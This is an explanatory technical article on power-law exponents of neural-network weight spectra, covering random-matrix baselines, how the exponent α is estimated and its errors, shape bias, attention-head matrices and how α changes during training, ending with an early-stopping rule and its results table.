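# Power-law exponents of neural network weight spectra during training

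## What is the spectrum of a weight matrix, and what does a heavy tail look like?

A neural network stores most of what it has learned in its weight matrices, which are rectangular tables of numbers that training adjusts. Before training, the numbers are random, and the eigenvalues computed from such a matrix fall in a narrow, predictable range. After training, many matrices in large networks have eigenvalues far above that range, and larger eigenvalues become rarer so slowly that a power law fits their distribution. Its exponent, α, usually falls as training proceeds. *Implicit Self-Regularization in Deep Neural Networks* (Martin and Mahoney, 2018) documented such heavy tails in dozens of layers from image and language models and used them to develop an empirical theory, heavy-tailed self-regularization (HTSR), which relates the exponents to how well a network has trained.

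The exponents are appealing partly because anyone who can download a model can compute α for its layers without any training or test data, and the open-source tool WeightWatcher automates this. If the exponents also shifted when a network acquired a particular skill, researchers would have an easy way to watch for it. It is unsettled whether they do, and some of the confusion comes from papers that use the word "exponent" for several different quantities.

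### From a matrix to its spectrum

A layer takes in a list of numbers, multiplies it by the weight matrix W and passes on the result. The multiplication rotates the input, stretches it by different amounts along perpendicular directions, and rotates it again. The stretch factors are the singular values of W. If they are 3 and 1, an input along the first direction triples in length and an input along the second keeps its length. Every matrix can be written this way as W = U S Vᵀ, where U and V are the rotations (possibly with a reflection) and S has the singular values on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere.

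Squaring the singular values gives the eigenvalues of WᵀW. For the matrix above, these are 9 and 1. A matrix with N rows and M columns, where N is at least M, has M of these eigenvalues, which together form its weight spectrum. Researchers usually plot the spectrum as a histogram, which many papers call the empirical spectral density (ESD). It shows how strongly the matrix stretches, but not the directions, U and V, in which it does so.

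### The baseline: a random matrix

Suppose the entries of W are independent random numbers with mean zero and variance σ², as in a freshly initialised layer. One might expect such a matrix to stretch every direction about equally. A very tall one nearly does. But when the numbers of rows and columns are comparable, chance alignments between the columns make some directions stronger than others, and the Marchenko-Pastur law gives the resulting spread. Divide WᵀW by N, so that the eigenvalues do not grow merely because the matrix is bigger, and let N and M increase with their ratio Q = N/M fixed. The histogram then settles on the density

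p(λ) = Q / (2πσ²) · √((λ₊ − λ)(λ − λ₋)) / λ

between the two edges

λ± = σ²(1 ± Q^(-1/2))²

and on zero outside them. At Q = 4 and σ² = 1 the square root of Q is 2, so the edges lie at (1/2)² = 0.25 and (3/2)² = 2.25. For a square matrix with the same variance they lie at 0 and 4. As Q grows, both close in on σ².

Some papers omit the division by N. Hadfield (2026), in *Patnaik-Pearson intrinsic dimension for internal representations of neural networks*, includes it, but uses the ratio of columns to rows in place of Q. Omitting the division makes every eigenvalue N times larger, which moves the edges of the spectrum but doesn't change its shape or the power-law exponent α.

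In a finite matrix, chance moves the largest eigenvalue only slightly from the upper edge. Martin and Mahoney put this deviation at no more than about 0.02 for the layers they studied, which had roughly 400 columns or more. Chance therefore doesn't explain an eigenvalue several units above the edge.

Trained layers have such eigenvalues. Martin and Mahoney retrained LeNet5, a small digit-recognition network from the 1990s, and examined a layer of 2,450 by 500 weights. Most of its 500 eigenvalues form a bulk that still fits the random-matrix (Marchenko-Pastur) curve, with an upper edge near 3.5. A small part of the spectrum lies between 3.5 and 5, and several isolated eigenvalues extend up to about 25. The largest eigenvalue is only slightly higher, about 30, in the first fully connected layer of AlexNet, the network that won the ImageNet image-recognition contest in 2012. But the bulk of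 AlexNet's layer has no visible edge and decays gradually into a long tail. "Heavy-tailed" refers to this gradual decay, not to a few large eigenvalues separated from an intact bulk.

Thamm, Staats and Rosenow (2022), in *Random matrix analysis of deep neural network weight matrices*, trained a network with three hidden layers of 512 neurons on small colour images and compared one of its weight matrices with random-matrix predictions. The spacings between neighbouring singular values and most of the eigenvectors (the directions that go with the eigenvalues) remained statistically indistinguishable from those of a random matrix. Only the eigenvectors belonging to the largest singular values departed from randomness. Thamm and colleagues conclude that most of the matrix is left over from initialisation and that the learned part is confined to a few strong directions. They also point out that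 if a network learns to imitate another network whose weights are random, even a perfect copy will look random, so a random-looking bulk does not prove that nothing is stored in it.

### The power-law tail and its exponent

Above some eigenvalue λ_min, the tail cutoff, HTSR describes the spectrum by

p(λ) ∝ λ^(-α).

The power law is a straight line with slope −α on a plot with logarithmic scales on both axes. Doubling λ divides the density by 4 when α is 2 and by 16 when α is 4, so a smaller α means a heavier tail. The share of eigenvalues above the cutoff that exceed ten times the cutoff is 10^(-(α−1)), which is one in ten at α = 2, one in a hundred at α = 3, and one in a thousand at α = 4. A layer with 400 eigenvalues in the tail would have about 40 directions this strong at α = 2 and probably none at α = 4.

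Martin and Mahoney fitted α values of 2.29, 2.25 and 3.02 to AlexNet's three fully connected layers. The exponent was 3.54 for the final layer of ResNet50, a later and much deeper image network, and 5.26 for one unusual layer of InceptionV3. Across 24 layers from image models and 82 from language models, more than 80 per cent of the exponents lay between 2 and 4. Martin (2026), in *A Spectral Renormalization-Group View of Learning*, treats α near 2 as the sign that a layer has converged.

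A fitting program will return an α for almost any set of numbers, though, even one that doesn't follow a power law. Martin and Mahoney report that a power law, or one with an exponential cutoff at the far end, fitted their image-model layers better than the alternatives they tried. Thamm and colleagues tested the tails differently and found no power law in most of the networks they examined. For transformers, the architecture behind current language models, *Early-stopping for Transformer model training* (2025) compares power-law with exponential fits and identifies the matrices where the power law fits clearly better. For one of these matrices, it did so in every dataset and configuration. It seems safest to treat α as a summary of how slowly the tail decays, and to leave open whether the tail follows a power law. The fitted value may also depend on the fitting method.

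### One tail, several exponents

The same tail yields different numbers depending on what an author plots. Take singular values first. Since λ = ν², a small step dν in the singular value corresponds to a step of 2ν dν in the eigenvalue, and the density picks up a factor of ν:

p(ν) ∝ ν^(-2α) · ν = ν^(-(2α−1)).

An eigenvalue exponent of 2 is therefore a singular-value exponent of 3. Other authors report the share of eigenvalues above a given size λ, which falls as λ^(-(α−1)). This is the usual convention for the Pareto distribution, the textbook power law, and Hadfield warns that its exponent is one less than the α of HTSR.

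A third habit is to rank the eigenvalues and plot size against rank. If the tail holds n eigenvalues, the number above λ is about n(λ/λ_min)^(-(α−1)). Setting that number equal to i and solving for λ gives the i-th largest eigenvalue:

λ_i ≈ λ_min (n/i)^(1/(α−1)), which scales as i^(-1/(α−1)).

At α = 2 this is 1/i: the second-largest eigenvalue is about half the largest, and the third about a third.

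| What the author plots | Exponent of decay | α = 2 | α = 3 | α = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Density of eigenvalues | α | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Density of singular values | 2α − 1 | 3 | 5 | 7 |
| Share of eigenvalues above a given size | α − 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Eigenvalue against rank | 1/(α − 1) | 1 | 1/2 | 1/3 |
| Singular value against rank | 1/(2(α − 1)) | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/6 |

The exponents in the last two rows change in the opposite direction from the rest. When a tail gets heavier, α falls and the rank exponent rises, so one paper can report an increasing exponent and another a decreasing one for the same change in a matrix.

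### Heavy-tailed spectra without heavy-tailed weights

A weight matrix can have a heavy-tailed spectrum even if none of its individual weights is unusually large. Its entries and its eigenvalues have separate distributions, and either can be heavy-tailed without the other.

Suppose first that the entries are independent and themselves follow a power law, with density falling as x^(-(1+μ)) for large x. *Traditional and Heavy-Tailed Self Regularization in Neural Network Models* (Martin and Mahoney, 2019) summarises the predictions of random-matrix theory. If μ is below 4, the spectrum of a very large matrix is also heavy-tailed, with α = 1 + μ/2. For μ below 2, *Stochastic Optimization Under Power-Law Spectra* (2026) cites a proof by Belinschi, Dembo and Guionnet that the limit is a heavy-tailed law rather than the Marchenko-Pastur law. That paper uses α for the index of the entries, which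 is μ here. If μ is above 4, the spectrum of a large matrix has the Marchenko-Pastur shape, even though the entries still follow a power law.

Conversely, a matrix can have a heavy-tailed spectrum even when its entries look close to Gaussian. One way to build such a matrix is to put heavy-tailed singular values between two random rotations U and V. Each entry is then a sum of many small contributions, one from each direction, which is why it looks Gaussian as long as no single direction dominates. The heavy tail comes from correlations among the entries. Randomly shuffling the entries keeps every weight but destroys those correlations, and the spectrum then takes roughly the Marchenko-Pastur shape.

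Trained networks resemble this second construction. Hodgkinson, Wang and Mahoney (2025), in *Models of Heavy-Tailed Mechanistic Universality*, treat it as established that trained weight matrices have strongly heavy-tailed spectra but elements without heavy tails, and use this to argue against explanations that start from independent heavy-tailed weights. *A Two-Parameter Weibull Framework for Diagnosing Transformer Weight Distributions* (2026) tracks the sizes of individual weights during training in one class of transformer components. Most of the distribution stays close to its initial state, though isolated entries become extreme outliers. These outliers are too few to give the whole matrix a power-law distribution of entries.

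Other objects in a network have spectra too, and their exponents are different quantities. Hodgkinson and colleagues list heavy tails in activations (the signals that pass between layers), in the sizes of gradients, and in the Hessian, which describes the curvature of the loss (the error that training minimises). Unlike a weight spectrum, an activation spectrum depends on the inputs given to the network. For gradient sizes, the power law can occur at the small end of the distribution. No formula like those in the table converts one of these exponents into another. The exponent also depends on which matrix an author analyses. For the Qwen2.5 language models, Martin fits α to the difference between the instruction-tuned and original weights, so his exponents describe what the later tuning added.

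### A particular mechanism, or training in general

Tracking α during training requires checkpoints, which are copies of the model's weights saved at successive points. For example, Martin and Mahoney saved the weight matrices of a small image network at the end of every epoch, one full pass through the training data. Each checkpoint gives a spectrum, and so an exponent, for each matrix. Researchers can then compare how the exponents change with other changes in the network over the same period. They have paid particular attention to two kinds of change because they are abrupt.

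One is the formation of an induction head. A transformer processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and its attention heads move information between positions. A head computes a query for each token and a key for each earlier token. The better a query matches a key, the more information the head takes from that key's position. The product of the query and key matrices, the QK matrix, determines which pairs match. An induction head continues a repeated pattern. If "Ada Lovelace" has already appeared once, then at the next "Ada" the head attends to the token that followed the first one and copies "Lovelace" as its prediction. Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024) call this a match-and-copy operation in *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, and note that in large language models such heads emerge at around the same time as a marked change in the loss.

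The other is grokking. *Grokking* (2022) reports that small networks trained on algorithmically generated data can go from chance-level to perfect accuracy on unseen examples long after they have overfitted the training examples. Once a network has overfitted, its training score has little room to improve, so a signal from the weights would be especially useful.

If α falls while an induction head forms, it may be because forming the head changes the spectrum of its QK matrix. But α may instead track overall training, in which case it would have fallen anyway because the network was learning quickly at the time. This second explanation has some direct support. *Why Heavy-Tailed Weight Spectra Predict Model Quality* (Wilson, Hodgkinson and colleagues, 2026) derives a score from the eigenvalues of a network's final layer alone and finds that it correlates closely with test error during training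 in large networks. The score is not α itself, but it too is computed only from the spectrum. Researchers can also compare the exponents with estimates of the local learning coefficient, a measure of complexity taken from the loss landscape.

No value of α can identify an induction head by itself. An induction head works because its QK matrix matches particular tokens with particular others, which depends on the directions U and V. Replacing U and V with other rotations changes what the head attends to but leaves every eigenvalue, and therefore α, unchanged. The case for a specific mechanism has to rest on when and where α changes. The exponent of that head's matrix should move when the head forms, and the exponents of comparable heads that form no such mechanism should not.

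## How is the exponent estimated, and how large is its error?

If α falls from 3.1 to 2.9 between two checkpoints, the weights may have changed meaningfully, or the difference may come from the fitting procedure. Choosing the tail cutoff, λ_min, causes the most trouble in fitting.

### The standard fit

Clauset, Shalizi and Newman (2007), in *Power-law distributions in empirical data*, set out a general procedure for fitting power laws to data such as city sizes and earthquake intensities. Martin, Peng and Mahoney (2020), in *Predicting trends in the quality of state-of-the-art neural networks*, describe how WeightWatcher applies the same approach to a weight matrix:

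1. Compute the eigenvalues of WᵀW and sort them.
2. Take one eigenvalue as a trial cutoff λ_min and discard everything below it. Let n be the number that remain, counting the cutoff itself.
3. Compute α = 1 + n / Σ ln(λ_i/λ_min), where the sum runs over the n remaining eigenvalues.
4. Compare the fitted curve with the data. For each λ above the cutoff, find the share of remaining eigenvalues that are no larger than λ, and the share that the fitted power law predicts, which is 1 − (λ/λ_min)^(-(α−1)). The largest gap between the two is the Kolmogorov-Smirnov (KS) distance.
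5. Repeat with the other eigenvalues as cutoffs, and keep the cutoff with the smallest KS distance.

The formula in step 3 is the maximum-likelihood estimate, meaning the α that makes the observed eigenvalues most probable. Above the cutoff, a power law has the density (α−1)/λ_min · (λ/λ_min)^(-α). Taking logarithms and adding up over the n eigenvalues gives

n ln(α−1) − n ln λ_min − α Σ ln(λ_i/λ_min).

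This is largest where its slope with respect to α is zero, so n/(α−1) = Σ ln(λ_i/λ_min), which rearranges to the formula. α − 1 is therefore one divided by the average of ln(λ_i/λ_min) over the tail eigenvalues, and a more spread-out tail gives a smaller α. Because the formula uses only ratios of eigenvalues, multiplying every weight by the same constant leaves α unchanged, as Martin and colleagues point out.

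The sharpness of the likelihood peak gives the standard error, (α−1)/√n, where n is the number of tail eigenvalues. The error grows with α and shrinks as n increases. With 50 tail eigenvalues, it is 0.14 at α = 2 and 0.71 at α = 6. Martin and colleagues consider the method very good for exponents between 2 and 4 but imprecise outside that range, especially above it. The exponent is therefore hardest to measure in layers with light tails, including those that have barely begun to train.

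Clauset and colleagues tested estimation methods on 10,000 simulated values with a true exponent of 2.5. Maximum likelihood gave 2.50. Fitting a straight line to a histogram on logarithmic axes gave 1.39 or 1.19, depending on how they drew the bins, and the reported errors were small in both cases.

### A worked example

Take a spectrum with ten eigenvalues: 1.0, 1.1, 1.2, 1.4, 1.6, 1.9, 2.3, 3.0, 4.5 and 10. With a cutoff of 1.0, the logarithms add up to 7.46, so α = 1 + 10/7.46 ≈ 2.34. The standard error is 1.34/√10 ≈ 0.42. Other cutoffs give other answers:

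| Trial cutoff | Eigenvalues kept (n) | α | Standard error | KS distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 10 | 2.34 | 0.42 | 0.10 |
| 1.2 | 8 | 2.35 | 0.48 | 0.13 |
| 1.6 | 6 | 2.49 | 0.61 | 0.17 |
| 2.3 | 4 | 2.66 | 0.83 | 0.25 |

The KS distance is smallest at 1.0, so the procedure returns an exponent of 2.34. The exponents differ by less than one standard error, and ten eigenvalues are far too few to determine which is right.

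### Searching for the cutoff or fixing it

A cutoff that is too low includes part of the bulk in the fit, and one that is too high discards good data. In simulations with a known cutoff, Clauset and colleagues found that the error in α grew quickly when they set the cutoff too low but slowly when they set it too high. In a deliberately hard test, the KS search located the cutoff well when the tail held about 1,000 observations. They suggest at least 50 observations for estimating α itself.

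Weight matrices often have fewer eigenvalues than the search needs. The LeNet5 layer described earlier has 500 in total. Every weight matrix in the language model LLaMA-7B has at least 4,096, but a matrix with 4,096 would still need about a quarter of them in its tail to reach 1,000.

The older Hill estimator uses essentially the same formula without the search. The researcher decides in advance to use the k largest eigenvalues and measures them against the next one down:

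α = 1 + k / Σ ln(λ_i/λ_ref),

where λ_ref is the (k+1)-th largest eigenvalue and the sum runs over the k above it. The only difference from step 3 is that the reference eigenvalue does not count towards k. In a small sample this matters. Using the top five of the ten eigenvalues above, with 1.6 as the reference, gives 2.24, whereas the standard formula with a cutoff of 1.6 gives 2.49. The gap is about (α−1)/n, so it is negligible with several hundred eigenvalues in the tail.

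Statisticians have found problems with the KS search. *Choosing the threshold in extreme value analysis* (2026) reports that the search tends to pick cutoffs that are too high and that the resulting estimate has a larger mean squared error than Hill's. This may be because the share of the data that the search keeps remains random even as the sample grows without limit, as *On a minimum distance procedure for threshold selection in tail analysis* (2018) shows. *Power-law size distributions in geoscience revisited* (2018) calls the rule ad hoc because nobody has shown why the smallest KS distance should mark a meaningful cutoff.

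In *Temperature Balancing, Layer-wise Weight Analysis, and Neural Network Training*, Zhou, Pang and colleagues (2023) describe TempBalance, a training method that fits α to each layer once per epoch and assigns larger learning rates (bigger weight updates) to layers with larger α. Choosing the cutoff by KS search made training unstable, so they fitted α to the largest half of the eigenvalues in every layer. This gave better test accuracy than the KS search and took less time.

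Their α is not necessarily more accurate. TempBalance depends only on how the layers compare with each other, and Zhou and colleagues say that the Hill estimator is not the best choice for fine diagnosis. Half of a spectrum is also likely to include much of the bulk. This method and WeightWatcher can therefore give different values of α for the same matrix, so a study should not mix them.

### What the error formula leaves out

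The formula (α−1)/√n assumes that the eigenvalues are independent draws from a power law, but they are not independent, because each one depends on all the entries of the matrix. In a random matrix, eigenvalues repel one another, so two of them rarely lie very close together. The eigenvalues of trained networks show the same repulsion, and Thamm and colleagues could not distinguish the spacings between them from those in a random matrix. When the average spacing is 1, the density of gaps of size s is close to (πs/2) exp(−πs²/4), which is zero at s = 0, whereas for independent draws the smallest gaps are the most common.

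Repulsion spaces eigenvalues much more evenly than independent draws. If an interval is expected to contain 100 independent draws, the count typically varies by about 10. For 100 eigenvalues, the random-matrix formula that Thamm and colleagues compare with their networks gives a variation of only about 1.2. If tail eigenvalues behave the same way, the usual standard error overstates how much α varies by chance. But most of the eigenvalues in that comparison belong to the bulk, and the few largest, which training has changed most, may behave differently.

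To include the uncertainty in the cutoff, Clauset and colleagues recommend the bootstrap, which draws new samples from the data with replacement, repeats the whole fit on each, and measures how much the estimates vary. The bootstrap has the same weakness of treating eigenvalues as independent. It also creates exact duplicates, which are extremely unlikely in a real spectrum because eigenvalues repel each other.

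The eigenvalues of a saved matrix are known almost exactly and are not a sample from a larger population, so the error that usually matters is how much α would differ if the same network were trained again with different initial weights and a different order of examples. This can be measured directly, without an error formula, by training the network with several random seeds and computing the spread of α. That spread includes the effects of correlated eigenvalues and unstable cutoffs.

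### Following one matrix through training

An unstable cutoff is especially misleading when α is plotted against training steps, because moving the cutoff can change α more than a real change in the eigenvalues does. In the worked example, moving the cutoff from 1.0 to 1.6 raises α by 0.15 although no eigenvalue has changed. If the cutoff stays at 1.0 and the largest eigenvalue grows from 10 to 12, α falls by only 0.03.

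The jump can be much bigger when the tail is curved. In the last fully connected layer of VGG19, an image-recognition network, Thamm and colleagues found slopes corresponding to α ≈ 2 in the middle of the tail and α ≈ 3 among the largest eigenvalues. If the KS search moved from one region to the other between checkpoints, α could change by as much as 1. Isolated large eigenvalues known as correlation traps can also distort a fit.

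The simplest protection is to fit the same number of eigenvalues at every checkpoint. Fixing λ_min works less well, because weights can grow or shrink overall during training, which moves eigenvalues across the cutoff even if the spectrum keeps its shape. But with a fixed number, the fit includes more of the bulk early in training, when the tail is short, so it makes sense to repeat the analysis with, say, the top 10, 20 and 30 per cent. A drop in α that appears with only one of these choices is weak evidence of a real change in the spectrum.

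Anyone who searches for the cutoff should report n and the KS distance alongside α. If α and n jump at the same checkpoint, a shift in the cutoff is the first explanation to check. Refitting the new spectrum with the old number of eigenvalues will usually show whether that shift caused the jump in α. Runs with other seeds then show whether the change recurs at a similar point in training.

### Bias from the shape of the matrix

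Exponents are also hard to compare between matrices of different shapes. Even before training, a power-law fit gives such matrices different exponents, because the Marchenko-Pastur edges depend on the ratio of rows to columns. With unit variance, the eigenvalues of a 512 × 100 random matrix run only from about 0.31 to 2.08, while those of a square one run from 0 to 4, so the 512 × 100 matrix looks lighter-tailed.

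*Eigenspectrum Analysis of Neural Networks without Aspect Ratio Bias* (Hu, Goel and colleagues, 2025) measured this bias in the image networks ResNet-34 and VGG-19 before training. The usual fit gave some layers a much larger exponent, α, than others, though all were equally untrained. In the final layer, α rose with the network's width. The bias persists after training. A final layer of 512 × 100 weights, from a network trained to sort images into 100 categories, had a larger α than well-trained layers normally do, so anyone interpreting α in the usual way would wrongly conclude that the layer was undertrained.

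Hu and colleagues' remedy, FARMS, cuts each matrix into overlapping submatrices that all have the same ratio of rows to columns, pools their eigenvalues, and fits α to the pool. On untrained networks this gave nearly the same exponent for every layer. FARMS also improved methods that use α. TempBalance normally leaves out layers with extreme shapes, and including them lowered VGG-19's accuracy from 74.19 to 73.22 per cent. With FARMS, including them did not lower accuracy. When they used α to decide how much to prune from each layer of LLaMA-7B, removing 80 per cent of the weights overall, FARMS reduced perplexity (a measure of prediction error) from 96.0 to 79.4.

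These results show that FARMS makes layers easier to compare, but not that it recovers a true exponent. The size of the submatrices also matters. With 500 × 500 submatrices, perplexity in the pruning test was between 88 and 99, so most of the benefit disappeared. Cutting up a matrix can also hide a learned direction. If the direction is spread evenly over all the rows and columns, halving both dimensions divides its eigenvalue by four but the upper edge of the random bulk only by two, so the direction stands out half as much.

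A single matrix keeps the same shape throughout training, so much of the bias should cancel when its exponents are compared over time. FARMS is more useful for comparing different layers, or attention matrices with other components.

### Single heads and fused matrices

The exponent is hard to estimate for a single attention head because its weight matrices are small. In the 160-million-parameter model of Pythia, a family of open language models with published checkpoints from throughout training, each layer has 12 heads and outputs vectors of 768 numbers. A head's query matrix maps each 768-number vector to 64 numbers, so it has only 64 eigenvalues. If half of them lie in the tail and α is 3, the textbook standard error is 2/√32 ≈ 0.35. Reducing the error to 0.1 would require 400 tail eigenvalues, more than six times the matrix's total.

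Multiplying the query and key matrices together doesn't help. The resulting QK matrix is 768 × 768 but has at most 64 nonzero eigenvalues. The remaining 704 are zero apart from rounding error, and one has to remove them before fitting. Otherwise the "largest half" rule would put the cutoff among the rounding errors, and the 64 nonzero eigenvalues would be such large multiples of λ_ref that they would pull α down towards 1. The baseline also has to change, because the Marchenko-Pastur law describes one random matrix, not the product of two. A better baseline is the product of the same head's query and key matrices at initialisation.

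A further trap is the way some models store their weights. Pythia keeps the queries, keys and values (the information that a head passes on) of all the heads in a layer in one fused block. In the 160-million-parameter model this block has 2,304 rows and 768 columns. If W is the block and Q_h, K_h and V_h are the parts belonging to head h, then

WᵀW = Σ_h (Q_hᵀQ_h + K_hᵀK_h + V_hᵀV_h).

With 12 heads, this is a sum of 36 terms. Its eigenvalues are not just the eigenvalues of the separate parts combined, and a change in one head's queries affects only one term. The block also has three times as many rows as columns, which introduces the shape bias again. A tool that fits α to the block as stored gives one value for the whole layer's attention and can't show which head has changed.

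The block therefore has to be split according to the order of its rows. Pythia stores the query, key and value rows of the first head together, then those of the second head, and so on. Cutting the block into three equal parts would produce three groups of four complete heads, each still containing queries, keys and values.

### Is a power law the right form?

All of this assumes that a power law describes the tail reasonably well, but several other distributions look similar over a limited range. An exponential tail falls by the same factor for each fixed increase in λ. A log-normal distribution, in which the logarithm of λ follows a bell curve, bends gradually downwards on logarithmic axes. Clauset and colleagues plotted 100 simulated values from each of three distributions (power-law, log-normal and exponential), and all three plots looked roughly straight.

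Another candidate is a power law multiplied by an exponential, λ^(-α) e^(-cλ), which drops off faster at large λ. Many papers call this a truncated power law, but Martin and colleagues use that term for an ordinary power law that stops at the largest eigenvalue. Hodgkinson and colleagues propose another family of curves, the High-Temperature Marchenko-Pastur laws.

Clauset and colleagues recommend two tests of a power-law fit. The first generates many artificial samples from the fitted power law and measures how often they lie at least as far from their own best fit as the real data do. If this happens in no more than 10 per cent of cases, they reject the power law. The second, a likelihood-ratio test, fits an alternative distribution to the same tail and checks whether the data are significantly more probable under one distribution than the other.

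Thamm and colleagues applied both tests to eight layers from four image networks, with a stricter rejection threshold of 5 per cent, and rejected the power law in six. Their fits to AlexNet gave the same three exponents that Martin and Mahoney had reported, but the power law failed clearly in the first two layers (p = 0.0004 in each) and passed only in the third (p = 0.999). In VGG19's last fully connected layer, the power law narrowly passed the first test, but a power law with an exponential cutoff fitted significantly better.

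Corral, Deluca and Ferrer-i-Cancho (2012) point out in *A practical recipe to fit discrete power-law distributions* that these tests can reject data simulated from a true power law. The tests can also be too lenient. The artificial samples consist of independent draws, but real eigenvalues may be more evenly spaced, which would make them follow a smooth curve unusually closely. The p-value of 0.999 is what one would expect in that case, since it means that almost every genuine power-law sample fitted worse than AlexNet's eigenvalues did. The layer with this p-value also has only 1,000 eigenvalues, against 4,096 in each of the other two, and small departures from a power law are harder to detect in a smaller sample.

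Thamm and colleagues' second argument doesn't depend on p-values. If a tail follows a power law, the local estimate of α should stay about the same along it, so a plot of the estimate against λ should have a flat stretch. They found no convincing flat stretch in most of the networks they examined. They conclude that the fitted exponent is a heuristic for describing spectra, not a property of the tail.

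Supporters of HTSR have not accepted this. In *SETOL*, Martin and Hinrichs (2025) still describe the spectra of well-trained layers as well fitted by a power law, and treat α = 2 as the value for ideal learning. The evidence from Thamm and colleagues seems strong enough to doubt that a power law fits well in image networks, but it covers only eight layers, none from a language model.

α can still be useful for tracking training when the power law fits poorly. If the number of eigenvalues in the fit is fixed, α − 1 is still the reciprocal of their average logarithmic distance above the cutoff, so a fall in α means that they have spread out, whatever curve they follow. Particular values are harder to interpret, because on a curved tail, whether a layer has reached α = 2 depends partly on the choice of cutoff.

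## How do the exponents change over a training run?

In the training runs studied, α falls steeply early and then levels off while the network is still improving. In one small transformer, it dropped from 9.92 to 2.44 within the first quarter of training, then rose to 3.13 by the end. Heavy tails also appear early in much larger language models, but the spectra of their attention heads later take on shapes that a single exponent describes poorly.

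### The 5+1 phases

Martin and Mahoney sorted the spectra they found into five phases plus a pathological one, a scheme they call "5+1". They treat a weight matrix as random noise plus a learned signal, and the signal gets stronger from each phase to the next.

| Phase | What the spectrum looks like |
|---|---|
| Random-like | The eigenvalues follow the Marchenko-Pastur curve. |
| Bleeding-out | Some eigenvalues lie just past the upper edge of the bulk. |
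| Bulk+spikes | A few large eigenvalues stand clear of an intact bulk. |
| Bulk-decay | The upper edge of the bulk blurs into a tail. |
| Heavy-tailed | The tail follows a power law, and no edge separates signal from noise. |
| Rank-collapse (the "+1") | One or a few huge eigenvalues dominate, and nearly all the rest are close to zero. |

The Marchenko-Pastur soft rank is one measure of progress through the phases. It is the upper edge of the bulk divided by the largest eigenvalue, and is about 1 for a random matrix and 0.14 for the LeNet5 layer described earlier. It vanishes in the heavy-tailed phase.

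The exponent α describes an actual tail only in the bulk-decay and heavy-tailed phases. In a random-like matrix, the largest eigenvalues crowd together just below the edge of the bulk, which makes the fitted α large. When a few spikes leave the bulk, the fitted α depends heavily on whether the cutoff falls among the spikes or inside the bulk. The first part of any fall in α therefore reflects eigenvalues leaving the bulk rather than an existing power law gradually flattening.

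Martin and Mahoney say that the phases can appear during training, but they assembled the complete sequence by comparing finished networks. LeNet5, which they trained themselves, started from random weights and ended with spikes outside an intact bulk, so its run covers at most the first three phases. AlexNet and Inception are heavy-tailed, but Martin and Mahoney downloaded them fully trained and had no earlier weights to compare.

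To get the whole sequence from one architecture, Martin and Mahoney trained MiniAlexNet, a cut-down AlexNet, on small colour images and varied the batch size, the number of training examples used for each weight update. With batches of 500, the fully connected layers ended training with random-like spectra. As the batch size was reduced to 2, the final spectra shifted continuously towards heavy-tailed, and accuracy on new images rose. To produce rank collapse, they had to apply an extreme penalty on the size of the weights instead.

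Each of these spectra comes from the end of a separate run. A layer trained with batches of 2 may well pass through the earlier phases during training, but comparing batch sizes can't show that it does. A batch size of 2 also gives 250 times as many updates as a batch size of 500 over the same number of epochs, so the differences between the spectra may partly reflect the amount of training.

### One matrix, epoch by epoch

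*Early-stopping for Transformer model training* follows individual matrices over 205 epochs in three small transformers that translate English into Chinese. Two have 9.6 million parameters and one has 19.2 million. Most of the analysis concerns the value matrix in the first layer of the encoder, the half of the network that reads the English sentence. The paper uses the standard fitting method, which estimates α by maximum likelihood and chooses the cutoff with a KS search.

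In the largest model, α was 9.92 at epoch 1, 2.44 at epoch 50 and 3.13 at epoch 200. A lower α means a more spread-out tail, because α − 1 is the reciprocal of the tail eigenvalues' average logarithmic distance above the cutoff. A typical tail eigenvalue was only about 12 per cent above the cutoff at epoch 1, twice the cutoff at epoch 50, and 60 per cent above it at epoch 200.

The initial drop of more than 7 is far too large to be a fitting error. The matrix has at most 400 eigenvalues, so the textbook standard error at epoch 1 is at least 0.45 and probably over 1. The starting value itself means little, though. At epoch 1, a log-normal curve often fitted this matrix better than a power law, and only the largest model had early exponents between 10 and 13. In the two smaller models, most exponents over the whole run were between 2 and 4.

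The rebound from 2.44 to 3.13 is harder to interpret. The study reports that the tail contracted, with fewer and smaller extreme eigenvalues. But the KS search also gave a higher cutoff at epoch 200 than at epoch 50, which can raise α by itself. With the cutoff fixed at 0.1 for all epochs, most of the exponents from the three models were between 1.8 and 2.6, a much narrower range than when the cutoff varied. So the changing cutoff probably explains much of the variation, and perhaps some of the rebound.

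The study divides training into three stages:

- In the first, α and the cutoff are high and fluctuate strongly. This stage ends at epoch 24, 25 or 27, depending on the model, or about an eighth of the way through.
- In the second, α settles below 3, usually near 2.5, and the cutoff near 0.1.
- In the third, the cutoff drifts upwards and the loss barely improves.

The start of the third stage is uncertain because the study fitted α only for epochs 1–55, 100–105, 150–155 and 200–205. In the largest model, for example, the last fit in the second stage is at epoch 55 and the first in the third stage is at epoch 100, so the change could have happened anywhere in between. In one of the smaller models, the third stage consists of only the last six epochs.

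The value matrix is also a favourable case, since the study selected it partly because its exponents changed smoothly. In the two smaller models, α fluctuated more in deeper layers. It was most erratic in cross-attention, where the half of the network that writes the Chinese sentence uses information about the English one. For most of the query, key and value matrices, the chosen cutoff rose during training, so early and late exponents describe different parts of the spectrum. Tracking one of these other matrices might reveal no clear stages.

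### A rule for stopping training

The same study proposes using the spectrum to decide when to stop training, which normally requires a separate validation set. Its rule relies on how well the power law fits, and not on α. With the cutoff fixed at 0.1 and n eigenvalues above it, the rule compares the KS distance d with a threshold of 2/√n. Training should stop at the epoch where

2/√n − d

is largest.

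The threshold is a very lenient test of whether the tail follows a power law. If the eigenvalues were independent draws from a known power law, d would exceed 2/√n in fewer than one in a thousand samples. Many other curves would also pass. With 100 eigenvalues in the tail, the fitted and observed shares could differ by up to 20 percentage points and still pass.

The quantity to be maximised rises when the fit improves, but also when n, the number of eigenvalues above the cutoff, falls. If n drops from 400 to 100, the threshold rises from 0.1 to 0.2 even if the fit is no better. Since the cutoff is fixed, n can drop merely because all the weights have shrunk.

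The rule picked epoch 100 for each of the smaller models and epoch 50 for the largest:

| Model | Stopping epoch | Loss at that epoch | Loss at epoch 205 | Excess over final loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9.60 million parameters | 100 | 2.381 | 2.347 | 1.5% |
| 9.62 million parameters | 100 | 2.436 | 2.403 | 1.4% |
| 19.2 million parameters | 50 | 2.104 | 2.025 | 3.9% |

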